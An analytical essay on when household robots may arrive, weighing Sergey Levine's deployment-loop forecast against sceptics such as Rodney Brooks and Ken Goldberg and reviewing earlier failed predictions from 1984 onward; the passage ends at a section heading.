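In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sergey Levine already thought that robots' bodies were nearly good enough. He described a 2004 Stanford video in which a robot, controlled by a person throughout, tidies a living room and brings somebody a beer. But he thought the gap in intelligence was "very wide" and grew with the number of unexpected things that could happen, as in a kitchen. A robot learning to wash dishes by trial and error, for example, would break all of them.

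Levine gave no date in 2020, so we can't tell how many years his forecast moved. But his view of common sense in AI clearly changed. In 2020 he suggested that AI might have to acquire it by acting in the physical world, in which case robotics would help the rest of AI. In 2025 he told Patel that five years earlier researchers had basically no idea how to provide it, but that they could now ask a language model what happens when somebody walks across a floor with a "slippery" sign on it and get a reasonable guess.

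At Google, Levine and his colleagues had filled a conference room with robot arms that repeatedly grasped objects, according to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview. The arms learned to pick up many kinds of objects, but this turned out to be a poorer stepping stone to harder skills than he had hoped. He concluded that a robot starting from nothing faces a harder problem than any person or animal does, like someone assembling IKEA furniture without ever having seen furniture.

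This is a good kind of reason to change a forecast, because he names an obstacle and what removed it. The rest of his plan is older. In 2020 he was already saying the best future methods would have a "perpetual improvement loop", in which machines get better the longer they exist.

### The deployment loop

Levine's argument for single-digit years depends on that loop, which he and others call a flywheel:

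1. A model pretrained on web data supplies general knowledge, and recorded demonstrations add basic movements.
2. The robot becomes good enough at one narrow job that people want it to do that job for real.
3. As it works, it records successes and failures. People nearby correct it, either by taking control or by telling it what to do.
4. Developers train the model on this experience. The new version fails less often and can take on more jobs, so more robots go to work and record more data.

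Corrections can be cheap. While working on π0.5, Levine's team found that once the model was competent enough, a person could improve it just by standing there and telling it to put the cup in the sink. Karol Hausman, another co-founder, argued in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that data from a working robot has a "basically negative" cost, because the work itself is worth money. Cheaper hardware helps too. The PR2 that Levine used in 2014 cost $400,000, while each arm that Physical Intelligence used in 2025 cost about $3,000. (Part of the difference comes from buying a single arm instead of a whole robot.)

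Patel objected that chatbots were already in wide use and had produced no obvious loop of this kind. Levine replied that AI companies do learn from how people use their models, though humans still do much of the work of turning that usage into improvements. He thought robots had a small advantage because anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded, while a chatbot user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

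Step 4 is the weakest, because experience of one job may not help with another. Tobi Springenberg, Hausman's colleague, described an espresso robot that pressed down on the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Between 30 and 50 human corrections fixed this. Springenberg said that, in this case, learning to press coffee better did not make the robot better at folding boxes. The same method could teach a robot to separate two boxes that had stuck together, but people would have to supply corrections for that too. He did expect some transfer between similar movements as the models grew.

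One part of the system, the network that estimates how an attempt is going, already improved with data from other tasks. It could sometimes detect that the coffee holder was at the wrong angle 30 or 40 steps, or roughly a second, before the robot failed to insert it.

Levine also said in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, an interview online by August 2026, that a factory arm making a million welds a month produces plenty of data, but a model trained on it will probably learn only to weld. Structured jobs are therefore easier to start with, but a model learns more from work in homes, which requires a safer and more capable robot from the first day.

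A little algebra shows why starting to deploy robots is different from having a loop that sustains itself. Suppose the experience from each robot improves the model enough for customers to take on $g$ more robots. Starting from $N$ robots, the total grows to

$$N(1+g+g^2+\cdots) = \frac{N}{1-g} \quad \text{if } g<1.$$

With 100 robots and $g=0.5$, the fleet levels off at about 200. With $g=1.2$, it passes 3,000 after ten rounds and keeps growing. A first paying customer shows that a robot is useful, but not that $g$ is above one.

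### Whether the loop has started

Levine told Patel that the loop starts when a robot can do something people care about competently enough to do it for real, but he didn't give a reliability percentage. Hausman said that 95% is fine for many tasks, though his example of one badly folded item in a hundred would be 99%.

Either figure may be enough for laundry. Levine's housekeeper would have to be far more reliable, because a robot that does twenty jobs a day with 95% reliability would fail about once a day for months. The loop can start with reliability well below what the 2030 forecast requires, so the forecast depends on how fast the loop raises it.

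More of the same data won't necessarily close the gap. Levine told Patel that scaling up current methods could take a robot from 10 tasks to 100, but that his company was still working out which data would make it robust, fast and able to handle unusual situations. Hausman reported that on the tasks used for π\*0.6, performance levelled off when the company kept collecting demonstrations in the usual way. Letting the robots practise raised performance past that plateau. But 机器之心 reported that when an interviewer asked Levine in 2026 what was most likely to make humanoids fail, he still named reliability and said that nobody had yet solved the step from 95% to 100%.

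Robots are now good enough to start doing narrow jobs. Hausman said in late 2025 that he had expected a robot to need about five years to do something valuable in a commercial setting, but that the company had achieved this about two months before he spoke. His forecast was too pessimistic, which is some evidence that insiders don't always overpromise.

That standard was easy to meet, though. Levine told Heater in May 2026 that his company's own deployments were "experiments" (*Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, 2026). One robot assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another made lattes that staff ordered through the office chat. Weave, the laundry company, told Heater it had 15 employees and more than 15 robots.

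Weave also provides the best evidence that the loop works, since its robots needed half as many interventions once its recordings went into the model's training data. This was one pass through the loop, with people involved at every stage. The result doesn't show whether a second pass would help as much, or whether training on clothes made the robot any better at handling dishes.

In the Peterman interview, Levine set a stricter milestone. A robot placed in a home or factory it had not trained for would have to improve from its own experience until it was reliable enough to be useful, without stalling at about 50%. He spoke of this as still to come. By his own standard, then, robots had started work by mid-2026, but nobody had demonstrated the self-improvement his timeline depends on.

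### The comparison with self-driving cars

Patel's main objection was that Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and most cars still needed drivers in 2025. Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics tasks, told Scientific American that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009 but he could not buy a ride until 2024. If household robots also took 15 years, counting from π0.5's first work in unfamiliar homes in 2025, they would arrive in 2040. Levine had several reasons to expect a shorter wait.

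He pointed out that many household mistakes do little harm. Parents may let a child wash the dishes alone, even though a plate might break, but they would never let the child learn to drive alone. This explains how robots could start folding customers' laundry while still too unreliable to drive a car. The argument applies less well to the full housekeeping job he described, which includes cooking dinner every evening. He conceded to Patel that some household work is safety-critical, and in 2026 he said that safety was a much bigger issue in homes than around trained workers. Tolerance for minor mistakes therefore brings forward the first useful household robot more than it brings forward one that can do the whole job.

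Levine also argued that a robot can correct a mistake, finish the job and learn from what went wrong, whereas a car that crashes can't try again. But a robot can only correct mistakes it detects, and in three examples the robot carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. He told Heater about one that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. In the Peterman interview he described another that couldn't open a drawer and began putting the utensils in the oven next to it. A third dropped a plate, rolled over it and recorded it as clean.

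Even when a robot notices a mistake, fixing it can be harder than the original task. In Levine's example, a robot makes a good peanut butter sandwich nine times out of ten and drops it on the floor the tenth time. It must then clean up and perhaps fetch a mop. He called handling such cases basically equivalent to the whole problem of AI.

Levine's most convincing reason is that developers now start with much better models. In 2009 engineers could build a perception system that worked well in a demonstration but failed in new surroundings. By 2025 learned systems coped with new places far better. Levine said this makes 2025 a better starting year than 2009, but doesn't make household work easier than driving.

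Later evidence supports Levine here. In May 2026 he told Heater that the bottleneck was moving from basic movements to judgement, which he considered good news because language-model researchers already work on similar problems. By that autumn, GPT-6 Astra was beating trained robot policies on open-ended instructions and unfamiliar scenes, though not on precise work. If progress on chatbots keeps improving robots' judgement, robotics companies will have much less to solve themselves than the self-driving companies did.

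Cars also had an advantage in collecting data, because people were already driving them. In the 2020 interview, Fridman mentioned that Tesla was approaching a million vehicles on the road, all of them potentially supplying data. Five years later, Patel still thought it might be many years before most cars drove themselves. A huge fleet didn't quickly make self-driving reliable enough, which counts against any simple version of the deployment loop. Levine could reply that the methods of 2020 made poor use of such data, and he said at the time that learning well from recorded experience was an unsolved algorithmic problem. But household robots have no comparable fleet. Levine told Heater that with a million robots at work, the difficulty would be choosing which data to throw away, but the industry has not yet reached that number.

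Together, his reasons make a wait of less than 15 years plausible, but none of them supports a figure of five years specifically. Levine finds the comparison with driverless cars encouraging. He said in 2026 that critics call robots the perpetual technology of the future, and that people used to say the same about driverless cars, which now carry passengers around San Francisco.

### Other dated forecasts

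Other people working on robots have given dates, though usually for an easier event than a robot housekeeper.

| Who, and when | Event | Date given or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot runs a house as well as a housekeeper | Median of about 2030 |
| Rintamaki, early 2026 | Human-speed manipulation with at least 90% general reliability | Possible by the end of 2026 |
| Holson, mid-2026 | Home robots | 2032 at the earliest |
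| Levine, by August 2026 | The data loop starts in structured workplaces | 2026 or 2027 |
| Levine, by August 2026 | The data loop starts in less structured places, such as homes | A few years later, probably within a decade |
| Wang Xingxing, 2026 | Robotics has its "ChatGPT moment" | 2028 or 2029, or 2031 to 2036 if progress is slow |

Holson's forecast is the most useful comparison because he doesn't work for Physical Intelligence. The company's results led him to cut his minimum wait for home robots from 15 years to six, but his earliest date is still about two years after Levine's median. He may have a finished product in mind, whereas Levine was talking about what a robot could do. Holson also thinks that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data.

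Wang, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, gave a range so wide that almost any outcome before the late 2030s would fit. A "ChatGPT moment" is also a much lesser achievement than a dependable robot housekeeper, since ChatGPT was useful while it was still often wrong. Levine made this point himself in 2026. People can reword a question until a chatbot gets it right, but a robot loses most of its value if somebody has to stand beside it.

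Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Language models took about five years to get from GPT-3 in 2020 to the programming agent Claude Code in 2025. The same pace from RT-2 in July 2023 would bring similarly capable robots in mid-2028. Levine's account suggests that this is too early. He said in the Peterman interview that robotics had not yet reached the stage where larger models and more data bring predictable gains, which made the speed of progress very hard to foresee.

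Rintamaki's forecast in *The One Nine Thesis* has the earliest deadline. He thought robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% reliability across general tasks, by the end of 2026, and called the claim very provocative. As of early December, it looks wrong, because π0.7 succeeded at only 60% to 80% of new tasks and most robots remained much slower than people.

Levine did not give a new median estimate for the robot housekeeper in his 2026 interviews. Heater refused to ask him for a prediction because everything in robotics is always five to ten years away, and Levine replied that this is about as far ahead as people can reasonably see. If so, a forecast of "five years" partly reflects how little anyone can see beyond that point.

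His later dates also fit awkwardly with 2030. His estimate that less structured settings were "a few more years out" referred to when the loop would start there, long before a robot could run the house. If it starts in homes in 2029, robots will have about a year to get from their first useful chores to six months of unsupervised housekeeping. Someone who accepts both of his statements should expect a robot housekeeper somewhat after 2030, unless experience from laundries and factories transfers to homes far better than experience pressing coffee transferred to folding boxes.

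## Rodney Brooks and the case for longer timelines

Rodney Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036, and VLAs have not changed his mind. Brooks led a robotics group at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots before it failed. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take over the work within two years. Brooks and the more optimistic Levine each have a business that would suffer if their forecasts were wrong.

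### The 2018 predictions

Brooks (2018) based *My Dated Predictions* on the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstrations. Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen, and a few also give a year by which it will. He reviews the list every January and has promised to continue until 2050, when he will be 95.

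Brooks added comments in his January 2026 scorecard and went through his list of predictions again that July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Comment in January 2026 | Decision in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Suction grippers much better; very slow progress on jointed hands | Kept |
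| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026; expensive product not before 2030; affordable one not before 2035 | No demonstration that copes with clutter and even one step | Kept, with the product dates "in real danger" |
| Physical help for elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | A few single-task demonstrations, nothing general in sight | Declared correct 18 months early |
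| Carrying a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025; in use not before 2028 | No demonstration; nothing in use this decade | Declared correct 18 months early |

Brooks never edits his original predictions, so VLAs changed none of these dates. Any change in his views would appear in his comments and new predictions, which have become more pessimistic. In January 2023, six months before RT-2, he wrote that dexterity was "a long way off", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*. Three years later he listed VLAs among the "current darling technologies" and wrote that learning methods had failed to speed up progress on jointed hands.

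He had also made a new set of forecasts in spring 2025, running to January 2036 (Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*). One was that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands until then. Brooks added in the January scorecard that it might still improve markedly, because he considered its current level worse than pathetic.

Brooks's July review also dropped the long tables of yearly comments. He will now discuss each 2018 prediction only when its date comes up, but will review humanoids every January until 2037.

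Brooks thinks his record is good, if slightly too optimistic. But a prediction of "not before 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2078, and predicting "not before 2019" for every robot on the list would also have earned a perfect score. The record therefore shows that Brooks was not too pessimistic, but it is little evidence of whether he can tell a ten-year problem from a forty-year one. Only the prediction about hands has an end date, 2040.

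A VLA also can't easily help a robot pass Brooks's test for home robots. π0.5's robots worked in unfamiliar homes, but they ran on wheels and couldn't have climbed a single step. Brooks wrote in July that the "homes" in humanoid videos were movie sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. Two months later Figure announced that its humanoid was working in 30 rented homes. Those homes sound much closer to what he asked for, and he will have to address them in his next scorecard.

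One of his closest colleagues did bring his forecast forward: Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics, works with Brooks at Robust.AI.

### The argument from touch

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, gave his reasons in September 2025. He began with three successes of machine learning, in speech recognition, image labelling and language. People often describe these as cases in which engineers fed in raw data and the network worked out the rest. Brooks argues that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form:

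- For speech, they cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
- For images, they gave the network a structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, so that it recognises a cat anywhere in the picture.
- For language, they divided the text into about 50,000 kinds of word and word fragment.

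Human hands rely heavily on touch, but nobody has a comparable technology for recording it, storing it and playing it back. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

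Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts. Brooks thinks such companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. A standard robot policy picks its next action from current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He estimates that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

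The match film shows that touch makes hands quick and sure, but not that a machine that never had touch can't learn the job another way. The woman had not practised with numb fingers, yet she lit the match in about 28 seconds, which is fast enough for Manifold's household robot market. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, and many robots can do neither.

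Brooks cited Holson's list of chores as an example of what robot hands could not do, and quoted Holson's complaint that people teleoperating robots get no useful force feedback. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots did several of those chores, including turning a key, without force sensors. That is strong evidence against the claim that contact tasks require touch data, though the robots succeeded only about half the time. The company's gripper was too wide for another chore on the list that Brooks had singled out, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Better hands would have helped with that chore, whatever data the company had collected.

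GPT-6 Astra's gains from simulated touch sensors support Brooks's view that touch is valuable. But they weaken his historical argument, because a general language model used the readings well without decades of touch-specific engineering.

Hardware may not be the main obstacle to robot dexterity. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 tactile sensors per fingertip, about the number of touch receptors in a human fingertip. But human receptors come in several specialised types, so matching their number doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity, and Sharpa itself is cautious about general-purpose dexterity.

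Brooks's point about learning the wrong thing has become outdated faster. Newer VLAs can plan their steps before they move, and π\*0.6 learned by practising, so a human operator's clumsiness no longer limits how well a robot can do. But neither advance lets a robot use touch to adjust its plan from moment to moment, which is what Brooks wanted.

In replies to readers, Brooks made a narrower claim than his essay's title suggests. He told one reader that he was arguing only against using ordinary cameras as the sole source of data, as Tesla and Figure had promised to do. He also praised an MIT project, which also uses machine learning, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and moves its fingers while the system records touch on them. In January 2026 he said that his doubts about learning itself "may not hold up", but that he was confident about the other two points for at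 least ten years.

Another reader raised what is probably the best objection, that enough video might make up for missing touch, just as text alone let machines master language without any experience of what the words refer to. Sceptics had thought that was impossible, and Brooks admits in the essay that the success made his own head spin. But the reader also pointed out that nobody has an internet's worth of data on dexterity.

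### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has put a number on that shortage. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, reasons as follows:

1. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model.
2. The largest dataset of teleoperated robots holds about one year of experience, and took somewhat less than a year to collect.
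3. At that rate, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT will be ready in 100,000 years.

He takes the first figure from a post by Kevin Black, the lead author of π0, so the sceptics' best-known number came from Physical Intelligence. Goldberg doesn't give a token count or a reading speed, but it is easy to supply them. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed without ever stopping would get through

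$$1.3 \times 300 \times 525{,}960 \approx 205 \text{ million tokens a year}.$$

A hundred thousand years of reading is then about 20 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a training set. Reading only eight hours a day would take three times as long.

The doubtful step is the third, from the size of the gap to the length of the wait. Goldberg presumably doesn't expect anyone to take the date literally. It requires that robots need as much data as chatbots, that only robot data counts, and that nobody ever collects it any faster. Changing those assumptions has an enormous effect:

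| Assumption | Wait |
|---|---|
| One year of data collected each year | 100,000 years |
| 1,000 robots recording around the clock | 100 years |
| Collection starts at one year of data and doubles annually | 17 years |
| The same, but robots need only a hundredth as much data | 10 years |
| Collection starts at one year of data and grows tenfold annually | 6 years |

Data collection has already sped up. Sawtell-Rickson reports that Nvidia trained a robot model on 40,000 hours of data, or about 4.6 years. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data from package-sorting machines in four years. But Ambi's data all comes from one kind of job, and a general-purpose robot needs more varied data.

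The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives the optimists' version of the calculation. It aims for 2 trillion tokens and counts one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second. That comes to about 6,300 years of continuous recording, which the post raises to 70,000 because no robot does something worth recording all day. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulated data and by another 10 for video of people, and arrives at 0.7 years and a cost of about a billion dollars.

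The last two divisions contain a mistake. Ten years of simulation and ten years of video for every robot-year make 21 years of data altogether, rather than 100. The answer should be

$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 21} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}.$$

That is still quick, but the post concedes that simulation and video may not help if the difficulty lies in the contact between gripper and object. Without simulation and video, the same 1,000 robots would need 70 years.

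Goldberg thinks contact is the hard part. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny deformations are very hard to model and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Smart Industry, reports that companies which pretrain on video see results after 10 hours of demonstrations, while VLAs need 100,000 hours. It gives no task or success rate for this comparison, and it acknowledges that turning predicted video into movement in real time is unsolved.

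A more convincing reply is that robots don't need as much robot data as chatbots need text, because they can get most of their knowledge from the web, as π0.5 and Astra did in unfamiliar scenes. The gap was therefore never close to 100,000 years for understanding rooms and requests, but Goldberg's worry still stands for precise contact, such as pushing in a plug. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), citing friction and touch among his reasons.

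The size of the data gap also depends on the unit of measurement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models are trained on, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. By that measure, a child takes in a language model's worth of data roughly every month. A year of robot footage would also exceed that amount if the cameras captured as much as a child's eyes. The same text can therefore amount to 100,000 years of reading or a month of seeing, so neither figure is a good basis for a forecast date.

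### Hurst and LeCun in 2026

LeCun thinks robotics companies are using the wrong methods, but he doesn't conclude that robots already have enough data. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October report in MIT Technology Review, he said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He also argued that approaches that succeed for language do not work for robotics.

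Eight months after Brooks's Davos remarks, Astra succeeded with open-ended instructions. Its developers had trained it by broadly the methods he was criticising, so this success is hard to reconcile with the second claim in its general form. His doubts about usefulness have held up better, since language models did badly at household chores in November.

Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move bins for customers, told MIT Technology Review that trying to solve the problem with more training data was "fundamentally flawed", in *Media Monitor*'s paraphrase. He said it is easy to build a robot that looks like a person and far harder to build one that moves like one. More data does help with some things, as π0.7's dependence on varied data showed, but Hurst could still be right that no amount of data will fix a badly designed body.

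Hurst expects robots to need another ten years, until about 2036, before they do useful work in homes. Levine told Patel that a robot might run a whole household by 2030. That is a harder task at an earlier date, so the two men disagree by more than the six years between their forecasts. Hurst's forecast also depends on whether remotely operated work counts. 1X's NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks, and if those tasks counted, the first deliveries to customers could prove him wrong almost at once.

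*Media Monitor* also reports that current VLAs are highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data. That was a fair description of most earlier models, but π0.7 succeeded at new tasks more often than not. It is still far from dependable, but being unreliable at new tasks is a different problem from being unable to do them.

### Caution among the optimists

The two camps overlap. In May 2025, six roboticists in Atlanta debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Their arguments appeared that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake argued for data and presented a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples. As the training data grew, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers had previously needed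 to program. Yet Tedrake also said that solving robotics "may take decades" and that robots will need to sense force and touch.

Daniela Rus, on the same side, already collects some of the data that Brooks considers missing. Her team records fingertip pressure, muscle activity and gaze while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. On the other side, Aude Billard argued that real-world data is scarce and simulation is limited, and Leslie Kaelbling warned that systems without an underlying model may work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg wanted to combine the two approaches.

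Goldberg expects learned models to overtake conventional engineering eventually. For the next few years he recommends using both, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then gather data as they work. This is close to Levine's deployment loop, but Goldberg relies on engineers to make the first robots good enough. The engineers would use separate modules for planning movements or filtering signals, so that they can test and repair each one individually. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out.

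Some groups using Astra have ended up with a similar mixture, using conventional geometry software for the joint movements. Brooks thinks camera data alone may be enough to train a suction gripper, because the soft cup handles the contact.

Companies that earn money from VLAs can also be cautious. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of the laundry company Weave, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Brooks quoted remarks from the Wall Street Journal in which Dogrusoz said humanoids are the right idea but the technology isn't good enough.

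### When robots will be common

Even if Levine is right about what robots will be able to do by 2030, most homes could be without one for decades. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued in August that forecasters often confuse four processes:

- **Research:** a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
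- **Hype:** a topic can go from obscurity to the business press in months. Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year.
- **Deployment at scale:** software typically needs 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
- **Economic change:** technologies that reshaped the economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

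Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk about one that drove on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a Google car in 2012. By August 2026 its successor, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

Brooks writes in the essay that once a laboratory technology is solid, a "gold rush" often follows, with major refinements every six months or so. This may count against his case, because Physical Intelligence released π0, π0.5, π\*0.6 and π0.7 at intervals of five to seven months. By his description, VLAs look like a technology that is past the slow research stage. He would probably answer that this is true of using simple grippers to move objects, but that research on human-like dexterity has hardly started.

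His point about deployment is much harder to dispute. One humanoid company's chief executive has predicted that its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Brooks considers the Falcon 9 rocket's growth exceptional, at 38% a year for eight years. *Media Monitor* puts worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at roughly 15,000. If shipments grew at the rocket's rate, manufacturers would ship about 75,000 humanoids in 2030 and about 220,000 in total from 2026 to 2030.

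That comparison is too harsh, because growth from a small base can be very fast. Bank of America's projection for 2026 is already higher than the rocket's growth rate would give in 2030. But the bank's projections still total only about 2.4 million humanoids by the end of 2030.

Brooks therefore disagrees with Levine about what present methods can achieve and how fast a working robot would spread. When a reader suggested that slow robots might still be useful, Brooks replied that speed didn't matter because current approaches won't learn the tasks, "Period." Goldberg mostly shares the doubts about how fast robots will spread, since he expects general-purpose robots to become common but doesn't know whether he will live to see them.

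Brooks also expects plenty of "humanoid" robots by about 2040. He thinks they will have wheels, one to three arms and, in many cases, two-fingered grippers or suction cups. A family that wants its laundry folded won't much mind whether the machine has legs. His argument is therefore a strong reason to expect long timelines for robots with human-like hands, but a much weaker reason to expect them for household robots in general. His prediction about hands could still come true even if a wheeled machine with simple grippers were doing most chores by 2032.

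People also disagree about whether a robot that gets remote help counts as autonomous. Brooks says that Waymo only appears to have delivered driverless taxis, because staff advise the cars from a distance and gig workers shut doors that passengers left open. In July he relaxed this standard for one prediction, about driverless taxis in 50 American cities. Under his original standard, a robot that folded laundry in a million homes with occasional help from a remote operator would not count as autonomous.

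## Earlier waves of household robot predictions

People have been predicting when household robots will arrive since at least the early 1980s, and the robots have repeatedly failed to arrive on time. Sceptics treat this record as a reason to doubt forecasts like Levine's. The strength of that reason depends on why each earlier prediction failed and whether the same problems would stop a robot that runs a VLA.

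### 1984: the next personal computer

In April 1984 Americans had about 4,000 personal robots at home. J. M. Cabet, who chaired a technology consultancy, predicted there would be 4 to 5 million by 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house*. The number would have had to more than triple every year to reach that.

A month later, after the industry's first congress, The Christian Science Monitor's *Personal robots* carried similar forecasts. Joseph Bosworth, who founded the manufacturer RB Robots, expected Sears to be selling a domestic robot in six years. Nelson Winkless, who wrote books on robots, expected an "explosion" within two or three years that would dwarf the personal computer's.

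Most of the evidence for these predictions was a comparison with the personal computer. Creative Computing (1983) had placed personal robotics where computers were in the early to mid-1970s, about ten years before they became a big industry. But early home computers could already compute, and better chips let them compute more, whereas the robots of 1984 could do almost no housework. They lifted objects of up to half a pound, and some followed tape along the floor. The April article described robots that sought out dusty areas to vacuum, but in May RB Robots admitted that its prototype vacuum cleaner didn't work well enough to sell. Even these abilities had taken ten times the money and effort that the pioneers had expected.

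The best-selling model was Heathkit's HERO 1, an educational robot that couldn't do practical tasks. Heathkit sold 14,000 in eight years, according to History of Information. *Robotic, But Lovable* (Ohno, 2018) gives sales of 800 for the RB5X, 120 for the TOPO I and about 60 for the Gemini. The four models' sales total about 15,000, a third of one percent of what Cabet had forecast.

The Gemini was the most advanced of them. It took spoken commands, kept a map of the house and plugged itself in to recharge, but it had no arm. Its maker, Arctec, charged $8,995, about $27,000 in 2026 money, and needed to sell 300 in the first year to break even. The Gemini failed even after Arctec cut the price to $6,995. One of its engineers, Michael Fowler, told Ohno that people scoffed at the list of features because they wanted something that could wash dishes and clothes. Joseph Engelberger, the pioneer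 of industrial robots, had said in 1984 that the industry would go nowhere until it made something really useful. He was right, but his prediction had no date, so any collection of dated predictions would omit it.

### South Korea: a robot in every household by 2020

In October 2005 South Korea's information minister, Chin Dae-je, predicted that every Korean household would have a robot in 2020, as We Make Money Not Art's *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot* reported. The ministry had a plausible plan to cut the price to between $1,000 and $2,000 by running most of the software over Korea's fast broadband network instead of inside the robot.

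In 2006 the ministry also announced a trial that would send five types of wheeled robot to 1,000 homes and 40 kindergartens to clean, read to children and identify visitors. UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) adds that people would control half of the robots by cell phone. The target date varied, since an article quoted by Econlib (2006) said the same ministry was hoping for 2013.

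LG (2017) announced that Korea's best-selling robot vacuum cleaner had sold just over 400,000 units there between 2003 and mid-2016. Korea has about 20 million households. Even if robot vacuum cleaners count as the promised robots, rival brands together sold four times as many, and no one threw any away, only about one household in ten would have had one.

Cho Hoon, the secretary-general of Korea's intelligent robot association, warned in 2004 that the public expected far more than the technology could deliver and that nobody had found a "killer application". Moving a robot's computing onto the network made the robot cheaper but didn't give it more to do. Smartphones later took over most of its remaining tasks, such as ordering pizza.

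Chin was promoting a policy as well as making a forecast, so it would be unfair to treat his date as his honest median estimate. But academics were optimistic too. In 2007 the roboticist Bruno Siciliano expected robots to be as common as cars in about 20 years, or around 2027, and perhaps by 2010 in Korea and Japan, according to Associated Content (2007).

### PR2, Baxter and Google's decade

The next three projects had much better robots, and their backers mostly avoided dates.

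Willow Garage, a privately funded laboratory in California, released the PR2 in 2010. Only laboratories could afford the robot, which folded the fifty towels at Berkeley. The predictions came from outside Willow Garage. A Popular Science headline, for example, called the PR2 the ancestor of Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Willow Garage closed in 2014. Its free software, the Robot Operating System, became a standard tool in robotics, but no successor to the PR2 reached people's homes.

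In 2012 Rethink Robotics, the company Brooks founded, launched Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that cost about $22,000 and that workers could train by moving its arms. The company bet that small manufacturers would buy robots that were cheap, safe and easy to teach. Springs in Baxter's joints made it safe to stand next to, but also too imprecise for many jobs, and competitors sold more accurate arms. Rethink closed in 2018. Although Baxter was built for factories rather than homes, it is a useful test of the idea that cheap hardware is all robots need.

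Google had more money than either, and in 2013 it bought eight robotics companies. Andy Rubin, who had run Android, led the effort and spoke of a ten-year vision. He left the next year, and in 2017 Google agreed to sell Boston Dynamics, the best known of the companies. A later project, Everyday Robots, had over a hundred wheeled robots wiping tables and sorting rubbish in Google's offices. Google's parent company shut it down in February 2023, a little over nine years after the purchases, as part of wider budget cuts.

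Five months later, Google published RT-2. The wheeled, one-armed robots in the RT-2 tests came from Everyday Robots, as did the 13 that had recorded the training data. Google's effort produced nothing that a household could buy, but the first VLA would have been much harder to build without it. A base rate that counts only products leaves out this contribution to research.

### Self-driving cars: late, then real

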